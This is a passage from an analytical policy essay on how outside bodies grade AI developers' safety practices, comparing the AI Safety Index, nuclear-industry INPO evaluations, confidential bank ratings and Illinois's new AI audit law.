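xAI is therefore the only company that may have withdrawn because of its grades. But it had kept answering after a D- and a D, so a third poor grade isn't an obvious reason to stop. The institute published xAI's answers, some of which were embarrassing. In 2024 the company reported having no full-time experts working on cybersecurity for frontier AI. Asked whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models, it replied "Not E's style", apparently referring to its owner, Elon Musk. On internal auditing, it wrote "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings".

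A lawyer who read those replies might well have told xAI to stop sending them. If so, the loss of cooperation came more from publishing the answers than from grading. Readers lost candid answers, since they would never have learned about Dan from a polished policy document. The institute could keep more of this candour by letting companies answer a few sensitive questions privately, but its panel would then be grading on evidence that nobody else could check.

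### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised the company, demanding documents or testimony. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven recipients. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was trying to stop the company from changing its nonprofit structure. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute among the recipients.

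Two of these, the Future of Life Institute itself and Encode, are connected to grading. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, sits on the index's panel. But both groups also campaign on AI policy. Encode had backed Musk's side in the lawsuit and supported California's SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that sending a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that he played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

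This explanation is more plausible for some recipients than for others. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and owns xAI, which competes directly with OpenAI, so OpenAI's lawyers had an understandable reason to ask about that relationship. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, says that it has never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and that it would gladly have said so if asked. OpenAI demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, which seems a strangely broad request if the aim was to find out whether Musk was funding the group.

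I don't think the subpoenas were retaliation for grades. The recipients had all criticized OpenAI, but one of them, the San Francisco Foundation, doesn't grade AI developers. SaferAI and the Stanford team do, and the press reports don't name them among the recipients. Encode's general counsel accused OpenAI of intimidation on the weekend before 14 October 2025, and OpenAI still answered the Future of Life Institute's winter survey, which was open from 13 to 31 October. A company trying to punish the institute for its grades could have refused to answer and lost only a little credit, though refusing during a scandal might have looked bad.

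The subpoenas could still discourage people from grading. Encode's counsel called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. The Midas Project said insurers had refused to cover it after reading news reports, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A grader that can't get insurance may be unable to risk even a lawsuit it would win, and a reviewer at a small nonprofit may decide grading isn't worth the trouble.

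This gives the Future of Life Institute another reason to separate grading from campaigning. If a different organisation owned the index and kept its own records, a lawsuit about the institute's campaigns or donors would be less likely to reach the panel's work. The institute should also warn reviewers that a court could order it to hand over their individual grades, even though it has promised not to publish them.

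## Choosing between a public grade, a confidential grade and a required audit

A grader could avoid most lawsuits by telling only the graded party its grade. Companies might also answer its questions more freely. But customers and legislators couldn't use the grade, and outsiders couldn't check it. A law that makes companies open their records solves a different problem, because it gets the grader evidence whether or not anyone publishes the result. Grading systems therefore differ in two main ways:

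| | The graded party can withhold evidence | The law gives the grader access |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is public** | The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Weakness: the panel can't tell poor practice from silence. | Los Angeles restaurant grades. Weakness: the card describes one visit, and an inspector may round a score up. |
| **The result is confidential** | The nuclear industry's ratings of American power plants. Weakness: people who live near a plant can't find out its rating. | American supervisors' ratings of banks. Weakness: the public can't see when supervisors act too late. |

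A grader with a legal right of access can still miss problems. A bank examiner can demand any file, but she has to know what to ask for, and the bank's staff know where the bad loans are. Both confidential systems are based on the idea that people will tell a grader more if it keeps their answers private.

### How the nuclear industry grades itself

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Membership is voluntary, but every company with a licence to run a commercial nuclear plant belongs. INPO's *The Role of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2025) describes how it grades them:

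1. About every two years, a team visits each plant and compares it with the industry's standards, which cover 15 areas and often exceed what the law requires. The team includes staff from other companies' plants.
2. The plant gets a written report and an overall score, from 1 (best) to 4.
3. Between visits, INPO analyses the plant's operating data and sends its managers a summary twice a quarter.
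4. If a company doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board. INPO can finally suspend its membership.

This costs far more than reading companies' websites. INPO has about 375 staff, including those on loan from the industry, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

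INPO doesn't publish its reports, and members may not pass them on, but it does send them to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the electricity companies own together. A poor evaluation can raise a company's premiums and, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, can affect what the insurer will cover. An executive at one member company told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives also have to explain their plants' results to each other.

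The industry pays for INPO and supplies most of its board, which would normally make a grader lenient. But the members have an unusual reason to want strict grades, because they believe an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. Each company therefore benefits when INPO is strict with the others. INPO still took time to establish its authority, and some members challenged it in its first five years.

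*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, who credits INPO for the industry's safety and calls its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It also notes that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO began. This is encouraging, but every plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The regulator and the technology also changed over the same period.

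The system may not last as new companies enter the industry. Of nine companies in a federal programme to test new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. One start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the regulator would oversee small reactors. INPO says a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so an established company can see how better operations save money. A start-up that hasn't built a reactor sees mainly the extra work, although insurers may later push it to join.

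### How American supervisors rate banks

Banks can't decline to take part. Supervisors examine every American bank on site, usually once a year, and rate six things from 1 (best) to 5: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). They then give the bank an overall rating on the same scale. This rating helps determine how closely they watch the bank, what business it may do and how much capital it must hold, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026).

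Examiners must give "special consideration" to management when they set the overall rating, so it isn't a simple average. When the supervisory agencies analysed their ratings from 2000 to 2025, management appeared to have the most influence on the overall rating. The agencies have proposed dropping the special consideration (Federal Register, 2026). Under the proposal, weak risk management would generally lead to a management rating of 3 or worse only if it created a material financial risk, although serious breaches of the law could still lead to such a rating.

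The agencies are choosing between grading a bank's practices and grading the results of those practices, and graders of AI developers have to make the same choice. The case for grading results is stronger for banks than for AI developers, because a bank's accounts give examiners regular evidence of its financial condition.

The proposed changes to bank ratings are hard to judge because the ratings are confidential. Anyone could comment on the proposal until 17 August 2026, but outsiders couldn't work out which banks would have got better ratings under the new rules. Banks also generally can't challenge their ratings publicly, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out.

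### Why secrecy might buy candour

The economic argument for secrecy comes from a model by Edward Prescott, which *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains without the mathematics. A bank that reveals a problem to its supervisor has to deal with the supervisor's response, and if the supervisor publishes what it learns, the bank also has to deal with the market's reaction.

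Suppose a bank knows about losses that its examiners haven't noticed. Fixing the problem would cost $20 million. If the bank hides it, there is a 30% chance that the examiners will find the problem, make the bank fix it and fine the bank $100 million. If the problem becomes public, nervous lenders will cost the bank another $40 million.

| | Cost of telling the examiners | Expected cost of hiding the losses | What the bank does |
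|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential result | $20 million | 30% × (20 + 100) = $36 million | Tells them |
| Public result | 20 + 40 = $60 million | 30% × (20 + 100 + 40) = $48 million | Hides them |

When results are public, the supervisor loses evidence from troubled banks, where it is needed most, since healthy banks have nothing to hide. A larger fine could prevent this. In this example, any fine above $140 million would make the bank tell the truth even if the result were public. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by the economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt, recommends tougher penalties. But a bank that is about to fail may not be able to pay, and a nonprofit that grades AI developers can't fine anyone.

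American law also forbids banks to disclose their own ratings, because otherwise the stronger banks would reveal theirs and soon only the weakest would be silent. Grossman and Milgrom described this unravelling. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, had to remind banks that the ban covers disclosure to insurers, some of which had been asking for ratings before selling cover to directors. INPO, by contrast, shares its grades with the nuclear industry's insurer, so confidential grades can still reach someone who will act on them.

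A confidential grade for AI developers would need the same rule. Otherwise the company with the best grade would announce it in a press release, and reporters would ask the others why they hadn't announced theirs.

The right choice also depends on the purpose of the examination. In 2009 the American government tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession, and it published the results. Prescott and Slivinski support the decision to publish because the purpose was to reassure investors, which confidential results could hardly have done.

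### The evidence that publication harms candour

INPO makes a similar argument about nuclear workers. In *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, INPO officials said that companies would become defensive if outsiders could read the evaluations. A company might then aim only for the legal minimum, because falling short of a higher standard would embarrass it.

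A consumer group tested this claim in court by demanding INPO's reports on safety incidents from the NRC, which received them on condition that it kept them private. INPO told the judge that it would stop sharing the reports voluntarily if the group won. Officials from both INPO and the NRC swore that workers would then be less frank about their own and their colleagues' mistakes. The group replied that workers had more to fear from their employers, who already received the reports.

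The judge sided with INPO in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1990). He admitted that testimony could not settle in advance whether candour would suffer, but both organisations believed it would, and he found that this belief was enough to damage their relationship. An appeals court reversed his decision in 1991, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991). In 1992 the full appeals court protected the reports, ruling that the government may keep commercial information secret if a company provides it voluntarily and wouldn't normally release it, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

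INPO's threat was more convincing than its prediction about workers because INPO could carry out the threat itself. The NRC would then have had to fight to get each report. An AI developer that gives a government institute early access to a model can make the same threat.

A little evidence points the other way. Until 1997 American supervisors didn't tell banks their own ratings, and opponents of changing this feared that it would weaken supervision. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* cites research that found no such effect. This shows that fears about openness can be wrong, but telling a bank its rating is very different from telling its depositors.

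### What the public loses

Secrecy can hide a grader's own failures. Mehran and Spatt say that examiners often put off a downgrade for months because they fear being wrong or facing a challenge from the bank's managers. In their main example, Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors struggled for more than 18 months before the bank collapsed in 2023, and the public learned about its condition only at the end. One analysis they cite found that the bank was effectively insolvent by September 2022. An examiner who knew that analysts would soon compare her rating with the bank's accounts would have had a reason to act sooner. But Mehran and Spatt concede that publishing the ratings probably wouldn't have saved this bank, because the ratings themselves were inadequate.

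In the nuclear industry, private safety warnings have sometimes taken the place of public ones. GAO found about a dozen cases over two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry privately. One case involved relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. Plant operators got the warning, but people outside the industry might not have known about it. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

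Outsiders also can't tell whether the regulator acts on what INPO finds. The consumer group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the regulator's reports on the same plants and concluded that the regulator had failed to address problems in all eight areas INPO covered, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. INPO's standards go beyond the law, so a regulator could be justified in not acting on some of its criticisms. But the public could debate whether that was the case here only because Public Citizen had seen the documents.

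The main argument against publishing bank ratings is that depositors might rush to withdraw their money. William Isaac, a former chairman of the FDIC, says that roughly half of the banks rated 5 recover, and that publication would leave them much less time to do so. Mehran and Spatt call the danger of runs a myth, and cite a 2024 leak indicating that 11 of 22 large banks had a mediocre rating for operational risk. No run followed, but depositors couldn't tell from the count which banks to leave, so the leak was a weak test of whether publishing ratings would cause runs.

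The strongest reason for keeping banks' grades secret, that a bad one could start a run, hardly applies to AI developers. They have no depositors, and a bad safety grade probably couldn't destroy a developer overnight. The closest equivalent risk is that publishing a detailed description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals before the company fixed the flaw. A grader can withhold that detail for a few months and still publish the grade.

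Isaac also suggests a compromise in which the supervisor publishes the facts behind a rating, such as any enforcement action against the bank, but not the rating itself. This would give outsiders something to check. They could still produce their own ratings, as political scientists do with the State Department's human-rights reports, but the supervisor could truthfully say that it hadn't issued them.

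### One body asks, another judges

The British government adopted a version of this compromise before the international AI summit it hosted in November 2023. It asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October. The same day, the government published 42 practices, in nine categories, that it thought such companies should follow, but it didn't grade any of them.

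Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 outside researchers, gave each company 2 points for each practice it clearly met, 1 for each it possibly met and 0 for each it failed to meet, with a maximum total of 84. At least two people checked every score. The group published its spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores.

| Company | Score | Grade on the researchers' scale |
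|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | C |
| Amazon | 58% | E |
| Meta | 48% | F |

These percentages are easy to misread. Anthropic could have reached 82% by clearly meeting 27 practices and possibly meeting the other 15, so it may have clearly met fewer than two-thirds of them. The grades also came from a rapid review of what companies wrote. Anthropic lost points partly because it seemed to have misunderstood what the government meant by data, and Amazon's answer was short.

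The division of labour was still useful. The government wanted these companies at its summit, so it would have been awkward for it to give Meta an F the week before. The researchers didn't have that problem, and they didn't have to defend their choice of standard because the government had written it. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which led the researchers to suggest that the government had worded it too vaguely. The government might have been slower to notice this if it had graded the companies itself.

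A company that resented its grade could complain to the researchers and keep working with the government. But this protection probably weakens after the first request, because the company's lawyers then know that outsiders will grade whatever it publishes, and they may write less.

Something similar happened in late 2024, though nobody planned it. *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (University of York, 2024) reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute led a conference in California that November, where developers discussed their safety frameworks. The following month, the Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks and gave none of them higher than a D+. The AI Safety Institute could keep talking to the companies because it hadn't given them the bad grades.

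This separation works for documents that a company is willing to publish, but not for confidential test results, because the outside judge can't see them.

### Government testers who publish

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, faces that problem because it can test models before release only if developers let it. In 2026 it nevertheless published unfavourable findings about the behaviour of models it had tested. No developer seems to have publicly withdrawn access in response. That is a good sign, but a company could retaliate quietly by giving the testers three days instead of three weeks, or a version of the model without its newest features. The institute could make this visible by stating in every report how long it had the model and what it asked for but didn't get.

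It also helps that the institute reports on models and doesn't give companies an overall grade. A developer can fix a problem found in one model before release more easily than it can answer a published judgement that the whole company is careless.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published unfavourable evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. These provide little evidence about whether public criticism makes companies less cooperative, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and the company therefore has no access to withdraw. The evaluations also suited a government that wanted to show that American models were better. The findings may well be right, but an equally critical report on an American company that had given the center early access would be a stronger test of its independence.

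### What the new audit law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect mostly in 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California and New York have their own laws on frontier AI but don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Several law firms have summarised the main rules:

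| Question | Answer under SB 315 |
|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer, every year |
| What protects the auditor's independence? | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result |
| What can the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks |
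| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days of the developer receiving it |

The right of access is a major improvement on a survey. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer can impose security and confidentiality rules on the auditor but must still hand over the material. This audit could establish whether a company follows its own framework, which grading by outsiders can't do.

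The rules on payment are weaker. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. But an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract, as pollution auditors in Gujarat could under the old system. The summaries of the Illinois law don't mention random assignment, central payment or re-checks, which were part of the remedy in Gujarat. Illinois could add them before 2028, starting with a list of approved auditors from which an official draws a name.

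It also needs enough competent auditors, because drawing lots won't achieve much if only two or three firms can do the work. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, supporters of the law have about a year and a half to build up the expertise.

The bigger limitation is that the auditor doesn't judge whether a company's framework is good enough. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the law's section on frameworks, so a company that promised little and kept its promises would pass. The auditor must also explain any deviations and recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer sends the state a copy of the report, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

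A developer has good reason to redact how it protects its model weights, but it might also redact an embarrassing failure and call it a security matter. The law makes the developer keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so an investigator could later compare it with the public one. It would be better for the auditor to state in the public version how many findings the developer removed and roughly what they concerned.

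### Other laws and promises

A California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' models, with some protection from lawsuits for certified developers. That protection would have given companies a reason to volunteer, but they might also have looked for the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register in which AI auditors would have to enrol.

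The European Commission has had the strongest powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a developer that refuses access. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, which means the developer doesn't choose the examiner. But the Commission has no duty to publish a regular grade for every company. If it rarely uses its powers, the public may learn less about most developers from the Commission than from a nonprofit's survey.

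American developers have also made promises under the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that stops cooperating with it breaks no law. Some developers have separately pledged to host outside evaluators. An evaluator working inside the company could see much more than a survey reveals, but she would be closer to a consultant than an auditor if the company could replace her or if she needed its approval to publish. A useful pledge would fix her term and budget in advance and let her say publicly if the company refused to show her something.

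### A procedure for choosing

A body that is deciding how to grade can go through four steps:

1. List the evidence it would lose if the graded parties stopped cooperating. If there is little to lose, it should publish.
2. Name who would act on a confidential grade. If no insurer, supervisor or group of peers would do anything about it, the grade is only advice.
3. Identify any harm that publication itself would cause, and hold back the details that cause it.
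4. Find out whether another body could do the judging, or whether a law could supply the evidence.

A nonprofit that can learn about AI developers only from their websites and a voluntary survey should publish its grades, after letting the companies check the facts. If companies stopped cooperating, it would lose only their survey answers, and participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey has grown since the institute began publishing grades. A confidential grade would be useless because the nonprofit has no equivalent of INPO's insurer. Publication would do little direct harm as long as the nonprofit uses public documents.

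From 2028 the nonprofit can also use the Illinois audits. Readers would need both the grade and the audit to know how strong a company's framework is and whether the company follows it. If the nonprofit gave a framework 30% and the auditor found that the company followed it completely, readers would know that the company reliably does what a weak plan requires. If another company's framework got 60% and the auditor found serious deviations, they would know that the company had a better plan but didn't fully follow it.

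A government institute that relies on voluntary access has much more to lose. Suppose it finds ten serious flaws a year, spread evenly across the companies, which fix them before release. Publishing a grade for each company would produce three further improvements of similar value, but companies that provide a fifth of its access would leave for three years. The institute would then lose six fixes, two a year. Publishing would be worthwhile only if the companies came back within about a year and a half.

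The developer can fix the model in response to a private finding, so the institute should report flaws to the company first, with a deadline, and publish its results for each model afterwards. Before testing starts, the two should agree in writing that the company may correct errors and ask the institute to remove dangerous details, but can't veto the report. If the company quotes a favourable result, the institute should be free to publish the rest.

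A testing body that relies on voluntary access should leave overall grades to outsiders and give them as much evidence as it safely can, including a list of the companies that refused access. If the government later gives it a legal right to test models, companies will no longer be able to respond to a bad grade by withdrawing access, and it should reconsider whether to grade them itself.
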